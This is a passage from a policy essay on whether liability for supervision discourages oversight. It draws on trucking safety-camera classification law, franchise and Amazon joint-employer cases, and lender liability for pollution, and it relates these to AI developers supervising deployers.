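Judges have ruled both ways on whether safety measures are evidence of employment, at least in other industries. The U.S. Department of Labor's *Opinion Letter FLSA2021-9* (2021) cites two decisions by the same federal appeals court. In *Parrish v. Premier Directional Drilling* (2019), the court acknowledged that safety training and drug testing at an oil-drilling site were control "in the most basic sense of the word", but held that they did not point towards employment. In *Brock v. Mr. W Fireworks* (1987), the company wanted workers on the premises around the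 clock, although state law required only that somebody secure the door. The court counted the extra demand as evidence of control. A precaution therefore seems riskier for the company when it goes beyond what the law requires, as a camera pointed at the driver usually does.

Losing a classification case can be expensive because drivers often sue as a group. The carrier may owe several years of minimum wages and contributions for unemployment insurance and workers' compensation. Some states also make employers repay work expenses, which are large in trucking. The U.S. Department of Labor reviewed the arrangements at one company that provided employees with a tractor and covered their fuel costs. Its owner-operators paid for their own fuel, repairs and taxes, and for a tractor that could cost more than $100,000 new.

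A made-up example shows how the risk of reclassification could outweigh the benefit of a safety programme. A carrier has 100 owner-operators, and reclassification would cost it $90,000 each, or $9 million in total. A camera and coaching programme costs $50,000 a year and saves the carrier $150,000 a year in crash costs, a net gain of $100,000. The programme stops being worthwhile for the carrier if it raises the yearly chance of losing a classification case by more than about 1.1 percentage points, because 1.1% of $9 million is roughly $100,000. A carrier that already sets its drivers' hours and forbids them to work for anyone else may be likely to lose with or without cameras, so installing them adds little to its risk.

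### The claim of a chilling effect

In 2021 the trucking lawyer Prasad Sharma took the industry's complaint to the Commercial Vehicle Safety Alliance, an association of officials who inspect trucks. In *Safety Technologies Policy*, Sharma asked the Alliance to support state laws that would keep safety measures out of classification disputes. Many fleets were using monitoring technology with their employees, Sharma wrote, but the risk of reclassification had "chilled more widespread use" among fleets with owner-operators. Sharma's law firm, Scopelitis, had developed a model law with carriers, state trucking associations and safety technology companies, which presumably hoped to sell more cameras.

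Sharma cited a 2017 study by the AAA Foundation, the research arm of the American motorists' association, which estimated that video monitoring in trucks could prevent 63,000 crashes and 293 deaths a year. Those figures do not measure how much of that benefit classification law prevents. If, for illustration, the benefit were spread evenly across all trucks, owner-operators drove a tenth of them, and the law kept cameras out of half of those, the law would account for about 15 of the 293 deaths. That would still be a serious loss, but any such estimate depends on the share of owner-operators' trucks that the law keeps cameras out of, and Sharma gave no number for it.

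The Alliance's policy committee closed the request without action. It accepted that the model law might encourage carriers to use safety technology, but decided that state labour rules were outside the Alliance's work and that it should not get involved state by state. It did not rule on whether the chilling effect was real.

Later that year, a Wisconsin committee heard the same argument for a similar bill. In *Testimony on Assembly Bill 691*, state legislators Spiros and Cowles (2021) supported the bill. Spiros said that carriers are generally liable for their contractors' accidents, so everyone benefits if carriers can apply the same safety practices to all their drivers.

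Daniel Drella, the director of safety at Schneider, a large Wisconsin carrier, gave the most detailed account. Schneider then owned about 9,000 tractors, and owner-operators supplied another 2,500. Drella listed measures Schneider had introduced over ten years, including alerts for hard braking, speed monitoring and reviews after accidents. Some owner-operators had added cameras or forward-facing radar when they replaced their trucks, but many had not. Drella said drivers' lawyers had successfully used required safety equipment and remedial training as a "sword" in reclassification disputes. He didn't name a case or say which measures Schneider had withheld from owner-operators because of the law.

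The best evidence that the law affects behaviour is in a letter to the committee from Steven Stanaszak, also of Scopelitis. He writes that the firm "must caution clients" that safety measures which worked with employees could help turn an owner-operator into an employee under Wisconsin law. He also cites a Virginia Tech study in which two carriers combined video with feedback and coaching, and cut safety-related events per mile by 37% and 52%. Of these measures, coaching looks most like an employer's supervision. However, the letter only shows what the firm advised, and some clients may have installed the cameras anyway.

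All six statements collected with the Spiros and Cowles testimony support the bill, so they include no reply from unions or lawyers who represent drivers. Such a lawyer could argue that close supervision is what distinguishes an employee from a contractor, whatever the reason for it. A carrier gets much of the benefit of employment without the cost if it can watch and discipline drivers as an employer would but leave them to pay for the truck.

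The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), the main association for owner-operators, wants its members to remain contractors and does not want carriers to micromanage them in the name of safety. Land Line's *Another independent contractor rule. What changes for owner-operators?* reports OOIDA's concerns about speed limiters and inward-facing cameras. For drivers who share these concerns, the chilling effect on safety oversight has an advantage, because a carrier that fears its drivers will be reclassified as employees has a reason to leave them alone.

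### What the state laws exclude

The states have responded with evidence exclusion, which bars courts and agencies from counting a safety measure as a sign of employment. Under the first of two short paragraphs in Tennessee's statute, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Motor Carrier Safety Improvement*, the "deployment, implementation, or use" of a safety improvement "shall not be considered" in deciding whether somebody is an employee, an independent contractor or a jointly employed worker. The rule applies under any state law and covers measures a carrier requires by contract as well as those it installs itself.

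The second paragraph defines safety improvements broadly to include devices, software, procedures, training courses, policies and operational practices. Cameras, speed alerts and coaching could therefore all qualify. The carrier must intend the measure to improve safety or compliance with traffic and safety laws, and use it primarily for that purpose.

Whether a system meets this condition can be disputed. A camera system may record hard braking and also show a dispatcher that the driver has stopped for lunch. If the dispatcher mostly uses it to follow up on late deliveries, a driver can argue that its primary use is not safety. The statute doesn't specify who has to prove this, and the dispute could require evidence about who looked at the recordings and what they did next. An AI developer's logs would raise a similar problem if the developer used them for billing and product research as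 well as safety. It is also unclear whether ending a driver's lease because of what a camera recorded counts as part of using the camera, which the exclusion would cover, or as a separate act of control.

Under Arkansas's differently worded statute, reproduced in PocketLaw's *Use of motor carrier safety improvement*, a safety improvement does not "affect, impact, or change" a driver's status. It also protects against a finding that the driver is the carrier's agent or its borrowed servant (a worker whom one employer lends to another). A finding of agency made Cargill liable for the grain elevator's debts.

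The definition in the Texas bill originally covered stand-alone training and policies, as Tennessee's law does. The version that the Texas Senate passed covers training, policies and practices only if they relate to a safety device or software (Hagenbuch, *S.B. No. 2807*, 2025). A coaching session about a camera recording would qualify under that wording, but a general monthly safety meeting might not. The exclusion later became law as part of an act mostly about driverless vehicles (Texas Senate Research Center, *Bill Analysis*, 2025).

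These laws don't change the rest of the classification test. A driver can still prove employment by showing that the carrier chose the loads, fixed the hours or banned work for competitors. The exclusions apply only to state law, so they don't affect federal wage claims. Nothing in the Tennessee or Arkansas text stops a crash victim from using a carrier's recordings to argue negligence.

The statutes may have another gap. They forbid courts to consider a safety measure that a carrier uses, but they don't clearly stop a carrier from citing the absence of one. A carrier without cameras could try to argue that its drivers are obviously independent because nobody watches them. If courts accepted that argument, carriers would still gain a small legal advantage by avoiding oversight.

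Tennessee, Arkansas, Georgia and Indiana had passed such laws by the time of Sharma's request. When Iowa passed one in 2025, Transport Topics' *Iowa Law Aims to Strengthen Trucking Independent Contractors* listed ten earlier states: those four, Alabama, Arizona, Kansas, Mississippi, Oklahoma and West Virginia. Wisconsin was not on the list. Texas followed later that year, bringing the total to at least 12 by late 2026.

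The Iowa law is weak evidence of an existing problem. Brenda Neville, president of the state's trucking association, told Transport Topics that "there has not been an issue in Iowa" and that the association saw the law as more of a pre-emptive measure. Court cases elsewhere had prompted the association to act. She also described the law as part of a national effort to strengthen the independent contractor model. That goal would give carriers a reason to seek these laws even if no carrier had ever delayed buying a camera, though they may also want safer trucks.

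### The federal rules since 2021

On 19 January 2021, the last full day of the first Trump administration, the Labor Department gave the industry almost everything it wanted. The main carriers' association had asked for a ruling, according to American Trucking Associations' *ATA Welcomes Department of Labor Opinion on Independent Contractor Safety Requirements* (2021). The department considered four measures:

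- cameras facing inwards and outwards, with coaching after unsafe events
- live monitoring of speeding, signalling and engine data
- a speed limiter that adjusts to the truck's location, at the driver's expense
- monthly safety meetings, quarterly reviews and a quarterly online course

The U.S. Department of Labor concluded that none of the safety measures it considered, including speed limiters and driver meetings, counted as control under federal wage law. It reasoned that because federal law makes carriers responsible for their contractors' safety, carriers have a strong incentive to promote safety among all their drivers. A speed limiter only prevents driving that is already illegal, and the meetings teach drivers what the law requires.

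This reasoning is more convincing for some measures than for others. Laws against speeding and dangerous driving don't require anyone to buy a particular device or put a camera in the cab. *Brock*, which the department cited in a footnote, depended on the same difference between what the law required and what the company did. Carriers had little time to rely on the letter, because the department withdrew it under the new Biden administration on 26 January, a week after issuing it.

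The department's general rule on contractors has changed almost as often. Its January 2021 rule did not treat health and safety standards as a sign of employment. The Biden administration withdrew that rule too, but a federal court in Texas held the withdrawal unlawful in 2022. A replacement took effect in March 2024, according to National Law Review's *DOL Finalizes New Independent Contractor Rule* (2026). The new rule exempted only measures taken solely to comply with a specific law, so a carrier's own safety standards could count as control. Supervision by technology could also count as control.

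The second Trump administration stopped enforcing the 2024 rule in May 2025 and announced its replacement on 19 November 2026. The Trucker's *TCA Capitol Recap* reports that the Truckload Carriers Association had asked the department to make clear that safety requirements are not employer control. The new rule largely does so, including for standards that no law requires. But after OOIDA objected, the department added that detailed instructions about how, when or where to work may indicate employment even if the company describes them as safety measures.

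| Federal position | Measures the law requires | A carrier's own safety measures |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion letter, January 2021 (withdrawn after a week) | Not control | Not control in the four situations described |
| Rule in effect from March 2024 | Not control if compliance is the sole purpose | May be control |
| Rule announced in November 2026 | Not control | Not control if a genuine standard, but detailed instructions may be |

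A carrier that requires a camera probably faces less legal risk under the new rule than under the 2024 one. The risk is greater if the carrier uses the camera to tell a driver when to take breaks, because the department will look at how a requirement works in practice. This scrutiny makes it harder to disguise ordinary management as a safety measure, but it also leaves some uncertainty about coaching, which often consists of detailed instructions.

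The rule takes effect on 22 January 2027, and lawyers expect challenges to it, according to National Law Review's *DOL Final Independent Contractor Rule* (2026). It binds the department's investigators but not the courts, and it doesn't override state law. Federal policy on this point has also reversed with each change of administration since 2021. A company deciding whether to pay for a monitoring system that will last for years might reasonably give the current rule limited weight.

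### Whether the law keeps cameras out of trucks

If classification law made owner-operator fleets much less safe, they might be expected to crash more often. The National Academies' *Analysis of Carrier-Level Safety Data* (2024) compared 1,365 large carriers, with about 615,000 trucks in total, from 2009 to 2022. It adjusted for differences such as carrier size, type of freight and miles per truck. The table gives the results for fleets that used only leased owner-operators, relative to fleets that used only employees.

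| Measure | Owner-operator fleets compared with employee fleets |
|---|---|
| Violations of driving-hours rules | 32% more |
| Vehicle maintenance violations | 27% more |
| Unsafe driving violations | No clear difference |
| Fatal crashes | No clear difference |
| Injury crashes | About 5% fewer |
| Crashes requiring a tow | 7% fewer |

Weaker supervision by carriers could explain owner-operators' extra violations, but money is a simpler explanation. Owner-operators get more money for each job because they pay for the truck, so they lose more by stopping to rest or taking the truck in for repairs. The lower crash rates don't show that monitoring is unnecessary. Owner-operators may be more experienced or drive safer routes, differences the National Academies could not fully account for, and they might crash even less with cameras. The data do not record which trucks had cameras, so they can't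 show whether the law discourages carriers from requiring cameras.

Even a large gap in camera use between employees and owner-operators would not prove that fear of liability caused it. A carrier pays for the equipment in its own trucks, while an owner-operator may have to buy it. Some drivers dislike being filmed in a cab where they also sleep, and an owner-operator who objects can take the truck to another carrier. Carriers competing for drivers might therefore avoid cameras even if the law fully protected them from liability. However, the Texas Senate Research Center notes that a growing number of shippers want carriers with this equipment, which could lead carriers to install it despite the legal risk.

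The state laws offer a better test because states passed them at different times. When Texas passed its law in 2025, those in Tennessee and Arkansas were at least four years old, but the Texas sponsor's statement of purpose includes no figures from either state. Researchers could ask carriers, insurers or camera suppliers for records of which trucks had cameras, when they got them, and whether anybody coached the drivers. They could then compare owner-operators in states with and without a new law, before and after it passed, and use employee drivers at the same carriers to detect changes unrelated to the law.

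Suppose that camera use among owner-operators rises from 20% to 45% in states that pass the law, and from 20% to 30% in states that don't. Among employees, it rises from 60% to 75% in both groups of states. The rise for owner-operators is 15 percentage points larger in the states with the law, and the equal rise for employees suggests that camera use wasn't simply growing faster there in general. This would be reasonably good evidence that the old rule had held carriers back. If owner-operators' camera use rose by the same amount in both groups of states, the more likely obstacles would be cost, privacy or the remaining federal risk.

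The researchers would have to assign trucks to states with care, because a carrier may have its headquarters in one state, hire a driver in another and send the truck through several others. They could also study states where cameras should make little difference to whether a driver counts as an employee or a contractor. California uses an ABC test, under which a company generally has to show, among other things, that a contractor's work is outside its usual business. A freight carrier will often fail that test however little it supervises its drivers. If carriers avoid cameras because they fear reclassification, those that still use owner-operators in California should be less reluctant to install cameras than similar carriers in states where a driver's status depends mainly on how much control the company has over the work.

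## Franchise chains and delivery contractors

Trucking carriers often supervise individual independent drivers, but a fast-food brand or an online retailer may supervise companies with their own employees, which is closer to a developer checking on a deployer. American labour law can treat the supervising company as a joint employer of those workers, alongside the company that employs them directly. The supervising company may then have to negotiate with the workers' union and be held liable for violations of their rights.

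Franchisors, which license a brand to independent owners (franchisees), have complained since 2015 that this risk forces them to give franchisees less help. Amazon, by contrast, has monitored its delivery contractors' drivers even while government lawyers cited the monitoring as evidence against it.

Joint-employer law is a useful comparison because it can make a business that supervises another responsible for the other's obligations. The law protects workers, so it would not ordinarily make OpenAI liable for a talking bear's conversations with a child.

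### Control a firm uses and control it only holds

Suppose a burger chain's contract lets it order a restaurant owner to dismiss a cook. The chain exercises control over the restaurant's staff if it regularly gives such orders, but its control is only reserved if it has never given one. If the chain can be liable for reserved control alone, it has a reason to delete the clause. If it can be liable only for control it exercises, it can keep the clause but has a reason not to use it. An AI developer might likewise give up its shutdown right under the first rule, or keep the right but hesitate to use it under the second.

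The National Labor Relations Board (NLRB), the federal agency that enforces the law on unions, has gone back and forth between these two positions.

| Year | The NLRB's position | Can unused control make a firm a joint employer? |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | *Browning-Ferris* decision | Yes |
| 2020 | Rule requiring direct control | No |
| 2023 | Broader rule, which a Texas court struck down in March 2024 before it took effect | Yes |
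| 2026 | The 2020 rule again | No |

In *Browning-Ferris*, a case about workers whom a staffing agency supplied to a recycling plant, the board held that indirect control, or a right to control that the company never used, could support a joint-employer finding (Mondaq, *Labor Policy Pendulum Swings Again*, 2026). Under the rule that the board reinstated in February 2026, a firm is a joint employer only if it exercises "substantial direct and immediate control" over at least one essential term of employment, and that control has a regular or continuous effect (National Law Review, *NLRB Issues Final Joint-Employer Rule Returning to 2020 Standard*, 2026). A franchisor that once orders a restaurant to stop using a dangerous fryer would therefore probably not be a joint employer. Correcting the cooks every day is riskier, because supervision is an essential term, along with wages, hours, hiring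 and discipline.

The 2023 rule had also listed working conditions related to safety and health. Omitting them from the current list removes one reason for a firm to avoid setting safety requirements. But the omission protects firms less than the evidence exclusions that states adopted for trucking, because a safety programme that involves daily supervision can still count as supervision. According to Mondaq's *NLRB Reinstates 2020 Joint Employer Standard* (2026), companies should be able to enforce brand standards and safety requirements, but should keep their on-site managers from directing a contractor's staff.

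The Labor Department applies a separate test to claims for unpaid wages. Its 2020 rule required actual control, and under it, requiring another company to meet health and safety standards or obey the law did not make joint employment more or less likely. A federal court in New York struck down most of that rule, and the department rescinded it in 2021. In April 2026 the department proposed a replacement whose four main factors are who hires and fires the worker, who supervises the work or controls the schedule to a substantial degree, who sets the pay, and who keeps the employment records. Indirect control and a right to control would both count, according to National Law Review's *US Department of Labor Proposes New Rule on Joint Employer Status* (2026). A franchisor's unused power over a franchisee's schedules could therefore count against it in a wage case but not in a union case. The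 safety clause in the department's November 2026 rule on contractors would not settle joint employment questions, because that rule is about misclassification.

The NLRB's current rule may not last longer than the federal rules on truck drivers did. Republicans have held three of the board's four filled seats since August 2026, which gives them enough votes to overrule its precedents on joint employment, as National Law Review's *NLRB Republican Majority and Ralphs Grocery* (2026) explains. A later majority could reverse those changes. A cautious franchisor might therefore draft its contracts for the strictest rule it expects to face, and limit its involvement with franchisees' workers even while a lenient rule is in force.

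### Whether franchisors stepped back

The best-known estimate of the damage comes from the International Franchise Association, which in 2019 put the cost of the *Browning-Ferris* standard to franchise businesses at up to $33.3 billion a year, partly because franchisors were distancing themselves from franchisees to avoid liability. The association was campaigning against the standard, so it had an interest in a large number, and franchise owners who answer an industry survey usually know which answers would help the industry. The dollar total also doesn't show which kinds of help franchisors withdrew. A restaurant owner who gets less advice about advertising may lose money without anyone being less safe.

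*Browning-Ferris* applied to the whole country at once, so researchers can't compare states as they could for truck cameras. They could instead compare different kinds of help within the same chain. Advice on hiring, scheduling and discipline brings a franchisor much closer to being a joint employer than advice on recipes does. Suppose a chain made 1,000 visits of each kind in 2014, and in 2016 made 600 about staffing and 950 about recipes. The larger fall in staffing visits would suggest fear of liability, whereas equal falls would point to cost-cutting. If fear of liability was the cause, staffing visits should have recovered after the board narrowed its test in 2020, unless franchisors expected the narrower test to be short-lived.

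McDonald's seems to have increased its monitoring in the same decade. Reed Shaw, a lawyer at the advocacy group Governing for Impact, writes that in the 2010s the company began requiring franchisees to install technology that let headquarters track the speed and frequency of sales. Other systems prescribed how restaurants scheduled staff and screened applicants. Shaw's group had asked the NLRB to count surveillance as a form of control, and his account has no figures for the years before and after 2015. The account is also compatible with the franchisors' complaint, since a chain could stop advising franchisees on how to handle a grievance and start tracking their sales.

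The NLRB's general counsel, who acts as its prosecutor, had brought a joint-employer case against McDonald's, the country's best-known franchisor, in 2014, before *Browning-Ferris*. A later general counsel settled it without holding the company liable. According to Shaw, McDonald's control over its franchisees' staff grew stronger despite the legal challenge. Franchisors also have other reasons to keep checking on their franchisees. Customers blame the brand for a dirty kitchen, and under American trademark law a company that licenses its name without controlling quality can lose its rights to the name.

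### Control without responsibility

David Weil, who ran the Labor Department's wage enforcement under President Obama, has a different explanation of what lead firms do. (He is not the Weil who wrote *The Case for AI Liability*.) A lead firm is the company whose brand or business a network of contractors serves. Weil says lead firms keep detailed control over the work because their business depends on it, and shed only the responsibilities of an employer. "They're control freaks," he told Bloomberg Businessweek about Amazon (Eidelson 2026, *What Trump Delivered for Amazon*).

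If Weil is right, protecting firms from liability for oversight would do little for safety, because they would supervise about as much as before. Workers would also lose a party they could bargain with or sue. The franchisors' account, by contrast, implies that protected firms would resume the help they had stopped giving for fear of liability.

Amazon is a good test because its contractors' drivers do work it clearly cares about. It delivers many of its packages through small companies it calls delivery service partners. These companies employed more than 275,000 drivers by August 2024, according to ABC News' *US labor regulator says Amazon is a joint employer*. One partner, Battle-Tested Strategies in Palmdale, California, was owned by Johnathon Ervin and had Amazon as its only customer.

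Amazon requires its delivery contractors to share their drivers' live locations. It controls the AI-powered cameras in the vans, which flag unsafe driving. It ranks each contractor's drivers and marks in yellow, orange or red the places where a driver has lingered too long. It must approve new drivers, can order drug tests, and can bar a driver from delivering its packages. Much of this is described in records Eidelson obtained through freedom-of-information requests. Amazon says that its contract standards are common in the delivery industry, that contractors make their own decisions about hiring and operations, and that only a few trained people review camera footage, after a specific safety event.

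Only part of this is safety oversight. Seat-belt alerts protect drivers, but red marks for lingering mainly keep deliveries on schedule. Ervin says he sent Amazon's local manager videos of closed roads during a 2023 winter storm, and the manager still told him to attempt the deliveries. Amazon replied that it tracks severe weather and sets plans for contractors to adjust. If Ervin's account is accurate, the drivers would have stayed home under a firm with less control over his business.

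Fear of liability seems to have affected Amazon's wording. Amazon kept its monitoring in place, but it told contractors to "emphasize to your employees that they work for your company" and barred them from mentioning Amazon in job advertisements that referred to the background checks it required.

### Monitoring as evidence against Amazon

In April 2023 Battle-Tested Strategies, an Amazon delivery contractor, recognised the Teamsters as the union for its 84 workers. Amazon refused to bargain with the union, and its contract with the company ended that June. FreightWaves' *Second regional NLRB office rules that Amazon, delivery service partners employ drivers* reports that in 2024 two NLRB regional offices concluded, in separate cases, that Amazon was a joint employer of its contractors' drivers. These were prosecutors' findings and still had to go before a judge.

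At the Palmdale trial in September 2025, a government lawyer told the judge that the drivers worked "under the constant monitoring and daily critique of Amazon". She also cited the company's mandatory training and the data it required contractors to collect, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon Battles Claims of 'Control' Over Contract Drivers*. The agency had charged Amazon under the narrower rule from President Trump's first term, so its lawyers had to show control that the company actually exercised rather than powers it had not used (The American Prospect, 2026).

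William Cowen, then the agency's acting general counsel, had this advice for companies that wanted to avoid the problem: "stop sticking your nose in another employer's business." Another company could take that as a reason to remove the cameras. Cowen also told Eidelson that some companies hired the workers directly once the government decided they would be liable for them regardless. Supervising those workers then no longer adds a joint-employer risk, because the company is already their employer.

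In the 2024 complaint, *Order Consolidating Cases, Consolidated Complaint, and Notice of Hearing*, NLRB prosecutors also allege that Amazon broke the law by inspecting the contractor's vans more often and more thoroughly, and taking more of them off the road, because the drivers had joined a union. Amazon says that it ended the contract over repeated safety violations, including vans with faulty brakes. A stricter brake inspection might be sensible oversight or retaliation, depending on why the company ordered it. A rule that excluded "safety measures" from evidence would make such a case hard to prove.

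No judge decided whether Amazon was a joint employer. In April 2026 a new general counsel, Crystal Carey, who had represented Amazon in private practice, agreed to a settlement that would give the workers two weeks' pay and require no admission from Amazon. FreightWaves' *Amazon scores big win at NLRB over whether it’s a joint employer* (2026) estimated the cost at about $250,000, assuming pay of $1,500 a week. A judge approved the deal in May, and the union asked to appeal. As of August, the official docket, NLRB's *Amazon.com Services, LLC and its agent Amazon Logistics, Inc*, still listed the case as open, with no ruling on that request. According to House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats (2026), Carey's office offered Amazon a second settlement in June that also protected it from joint-employer liability.

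### Why Amazon kept watching

There is no sign that the monitoring fell. In 2021, contractors already had to give Amazon data on their drivers' location, speed and movement. In November 2026, two years after the complaint, *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans* (Rosenblum, 2026) described drivers logging in by facial recognition and working under a windshield camera. That is an opinion piece by a critic of the company, and nobody has published yearly counts of cameras or interventions that would show whether monitoring fell. Amazon might have supervised still more closely without the lawsuits. But it was recruiting contractors in 2018, when the broad *Browning-Ferris* test was the board's standard, and that test did not stop it from building the system.

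Amazon probably monitors its delivery contractors mainly for the commercial benefit. It delivered 13 billion items on the same or the next day in 2025, and it can't easily promise that speed without knowing where the vans are. Accidents give it another reason to monitor contractors, though crash victims can use its control over them against it. According to CVN's *Playlist*, a central issue in a trial over a boy hit by an Amazon delivery van was whether the company had enough operational control over its contractor.

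The penalty was also slow and uncertain. The NLRB cannot impose punitive damages, and Amazon's lawyer said the company would appeal as far as the Supreme Court if necessary. Four years after workers at a New York warehouse voted to organise, Amazon had not begun negotiating with them, even though it employs them directly.

The possible cost was still large. Amazon expected its contractors' drivers to average nearly $23 an hour after a pay increase in 2025, while full-time Teamsters drivers at UPS earned from about $23 to $48. If bargaining eventually raised pay by $5 an hour for 250,000 drivers, each working 2,000 hours a year, the raise would cost $2.5 billion a year. A company might give up some control to avoid that cost.

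But like a trucking carrier that already sets its drivers' hours, Amazon would have reduced its legal risk very little by giving up the cameras alone. It also assigned the routes, approved the drivers and could take them off the job, and it could hardly stop doing all that without changing how it delivers packages. By contrast, a franchisor that sets only recipes and signs could change its legal status with its first safety audit of a restaurant's staff. The deterrent should therefore be strongest for firms that are close to the legal line and have little commercial need to cross it. Many AI developers may be in that position with their smaller customers, since a developer can sell API access to a toymaker without directing how the toymaker runs its business.

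## Lenders on polluted land and hosts of online speech

Banks and online hosts serve thousands of customers whose businesses they don't run, so they could supervise less without changing much else. In the 1990s, American courts gave both a possible reason to supervise less. A federal appeals court suggested that a lender could owe the cost of cleaning up a polluted factory because it had the power to influence the borrower. A New York judge treated an online service as the publisher of its users' messages because it moderated them.

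Congress reversed both rulings in 1996. It listed what lenders may do without becoming liable, and it freed online hosts from most liability for what users post, whether or not they moderate. The change for lenders has produced some of the best evidence on the question, and it goes against the banks' complaint. Factories polluted more, relative to others, where the new law reduced their lenders' liability most.

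### A bankrupt print works in Georgia

The 1980 law on toxic sites, usually called Superfund or CERCLA, can make a site's owners and operators pay to clean it up, along with the companies that sent or carried waste there. Liability is strict, and any one of these parties may owe the whole bill if the harm can't be divided. Bellon (2021), in *Fresh Start or Fresh Water*, puts the average cost of a clean-up in 1995 at about $25 million to $30 million, so a lender that counted as an owner could lose far more than it had lent.

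A mortgage can make a lender look like an owner. Congress therefore exempted from liability as an owner anyone who holds signs of ownership mainly to secure a loan, "without participating in the management" of the site. It did not define participation, and in 1985 a federal court in Pennsylvania took the term to mean involvement in the day-to-day running of the business.

Fleet Factors, a finance company, had a claim on the plant, equipment and stock of Swainsboro Print Works, a cloth printer in Georgia. After the works stopped printing in February 1981, Fleet foreclosed on some of the equipment and stock and hired others to sell and remove it. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) later spent about $375,000 dealing with vats of sodium cyanide, some 700 rusty, leaking drums and 44 truckloads of crumbling asbestos, according to the Justice Department's *Fleet Factors Corp., Petitioner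 v. The United States of America*, a 1990 brief to the Supreme Court. The government sued Fleet to recover the money.

In May 1990 the federal appeals court for the Eleventh Circuit, which covers Alabama, Florida and Georgia, allowed the case to continue. It said a lender could be liable, even if it made no decisions about hazardous waste, if it took part in a borrower's financial management "to a degree indicating a capacity to influence" how the borrower treated the waste. This alarmed bankers, because an ordinary loan contract gives a bank considerable influence over the borrower.

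The decision was narrower than its reputation. Monitoring a business, or occasionally making a decision to protect the loan, did not create liability, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1990). The government had also accused Fleet of much more than having influence, and the court described its alleged role in the print works' finances as "pervasive, if not complete". A trial judge eventually held Fleet liable because of what its agents had done, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Fleet Factors Corp* (1993). Later in 1990, the appeals court for the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, held in *Bergsoe* that a lender lost the exemption only if it did "some actual management".

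### The 1996 list of permitted acts

The Supreme Court declined to hear Fleet's appeal, so the banks turned to the EPA. In 1992 the agency issued a rule under which a lender that had not foreclosed was liable only if it actually controlled the borrower's environmental compliance or ran substantially all of the borrower's operations, according to the dissent's summary in *Kelley v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The court in that case annulled the rule in 1994, and Judge Silberman wrote that the EPA had no authority to restrict the right of private parties to sue. Buzbee (1996) explains in *CERCLA's New Safe Harbors for Banks, Lenders, and Fiduciaries* that the agency kept following its policy, but that this did not bind a company that had paid for a clean-up and wanted the bank to share the cost.

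Congress then put most of the rule into a statute, in a spending bill several thousand pages long, without holding public hearings on the wording. Under the lender provisions in the U.S. Code's *The Public Health and Welfare*, a lender participates in management only if it actually does so, which excludes "merely having the capacity to influence, or the unexercised right to control". A lender can therefore keep a shutdown right without becoming liable for holding it, which a franchisor could not safely assume under the labour board's 2015 test.

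The statute goes on to list nine kinds of act that do not by themselves count as participation. Those closest to oversight allow a lender to:

- put environmental conditions in the loan contract, and monitor and enforce them
- inspect the site, once or repeatedly
- require the borrower to clean up a release of hazardous substances, or deal with a threatened one
- give financial or other advice to prevent a default or protect the value of the property
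- renegotiate the loan, or use its legal remedies if the borrower breaks the terms

Protection ends when the lender takes control of environmental compliance and so becomes responsible for how the site handles or disposes of hazardous substances. It also ends if the lender acts as the site's general manager or runs nearly all its operations. A bank may still tell a factory to remove its leaking drums by June and call in the loan if the factory doesn't. If the bank's own staff start deciding where each drum goes, the bank will probably lose the exemption. The listed acts are protected only while they fall short of such control, so a bank that issues very detailed orders still takes some risk.

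A lender that forecloses keeps its protection if it tries to sell the property as soon as is commercially reasonable. But the exemption covers only liability as an owner or operator. Buzbee reports that Alfred Pollard, one of the banks' chief negotiators, warned that a lender could still be liable for the waste if it took over a building, removed its lead paint and sent the paint for disposal.

### What lenders did before and after 1996

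Bankers had survey figures to support their complaint. Healy's *Broader Shield Is Sought Against Cleanup Liability* reports that 63% of lenders responding to a preliminary survey by the American Bankers Association, which was lobbying for protection, had rejected loan applications for fear of liability. American Banker's *Environmental Risk Real to Mortgage Banks* reports that a company selling environmental insurance surveyed 30 mortgage banking firms and found that 40% had backed out of deals at the last moment for the same reason. The Los Angeles Times' *Bankers Hail Plan to Limit Lenders’ Liability on Toxics* reports that 20% to 30% of a petroleum trade group's 11,000 members said banks had turned them down for loans within two years.

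Even if these figures are accurate, they describe lenders refusing to make loans, not failing to supervise loans they had made. A large bank that refused only one application would count among the 63%. Even banks exempt from liability have reasons to avoid polluted land, since it may be worth little as security and the borrower may go bankrupt paying for the clean-up. Jackson (2001), in *Environmental Risk Perceptions of Commercial and Industrial Real Estate Lenders*, found that most lenders were unwilling to lend on a contaminated property before clean-up, though a majority would do so afterwards.

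The Small Business Administration's *The Impact of Environmental Liability on Access to Capital for Small Business* (1996) reported a smaller problem in a survey of 1,322 small firms. More than one in ten of those that had applied for a loan said environmental liability had been a barrier. Riskier firms were more likely to be rejected by at least one lender, but across the whole sample they were about as likely as others to get the full amount they wanted and complete their project. Manufacturers did worse on both measures.

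The survey's regional results also suggest that *Fleet Factors* was not the main cause of borrowers' complaints. In the region containing the three states of the Eleventh Circuit, which decided the case, no more than 4% of firms reported a barrier. In the region containing California, where the Ninth Circuit had taken a view much more favorable to lenders, at least 15% did. Differences in industry or state law could account for that gap.

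Lenders also seem to have inspected more. Well over 90% of those answering surveys came to require an environmental audit for every commercial and industrial loan application. Among small firms that reported a barrier, more than 22% cited the cost of inspections that banks required. Liability may not have been the only cause, because in 1991 the Federal Reserve told its examiners to check that banks had safeguards against environmental risk. An audit before a loan is also legally safe, since the bank has no stake in the site yet and can refuse the loan. *Fleet Factors* was more likely to discourage supervision after the bank lent the money. Buzbee thought it might have done so, but expected banks to investigate and monitor less once the 1996 statute reduced their own exposure.

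Economists had disagreed about whether making lenders liable for their borrowers' pollution would increase or reduce it. In one model, pollution increases because lenders pass on the cost of liability. Suppose a factory's owner keeps $400,000 after repaying the loan, but only $300,000 if the lender charges extra for its legal risk. If an accident would bankrupt the factory in either case, the higher charge leaves the owner with $100,000 less to lose, and so less reason to prevent one. In other models, pollution falls because liable lenders press borrowers to be careful.

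Bellon tested these predictions by comparing factories in the Eleventh Circuit, where the statute abolished the capacity-to-influence test, with those elsewhere in the country, where it reduced lenders' liability less. After 1996, on-site pollution at the Eleventh Circuit factories rose by 13.7% relative to the others, and they became 17.54% more likely to commit at least one environmental violation. A later version published by the Census Bureau, *Fresh Start or Fresh Water* (2026), finds a 14.7% cut in pollution-control investment. Several research centres at the University of Pennsylvania, including one on environmental and social investing, funded the 2021 version.

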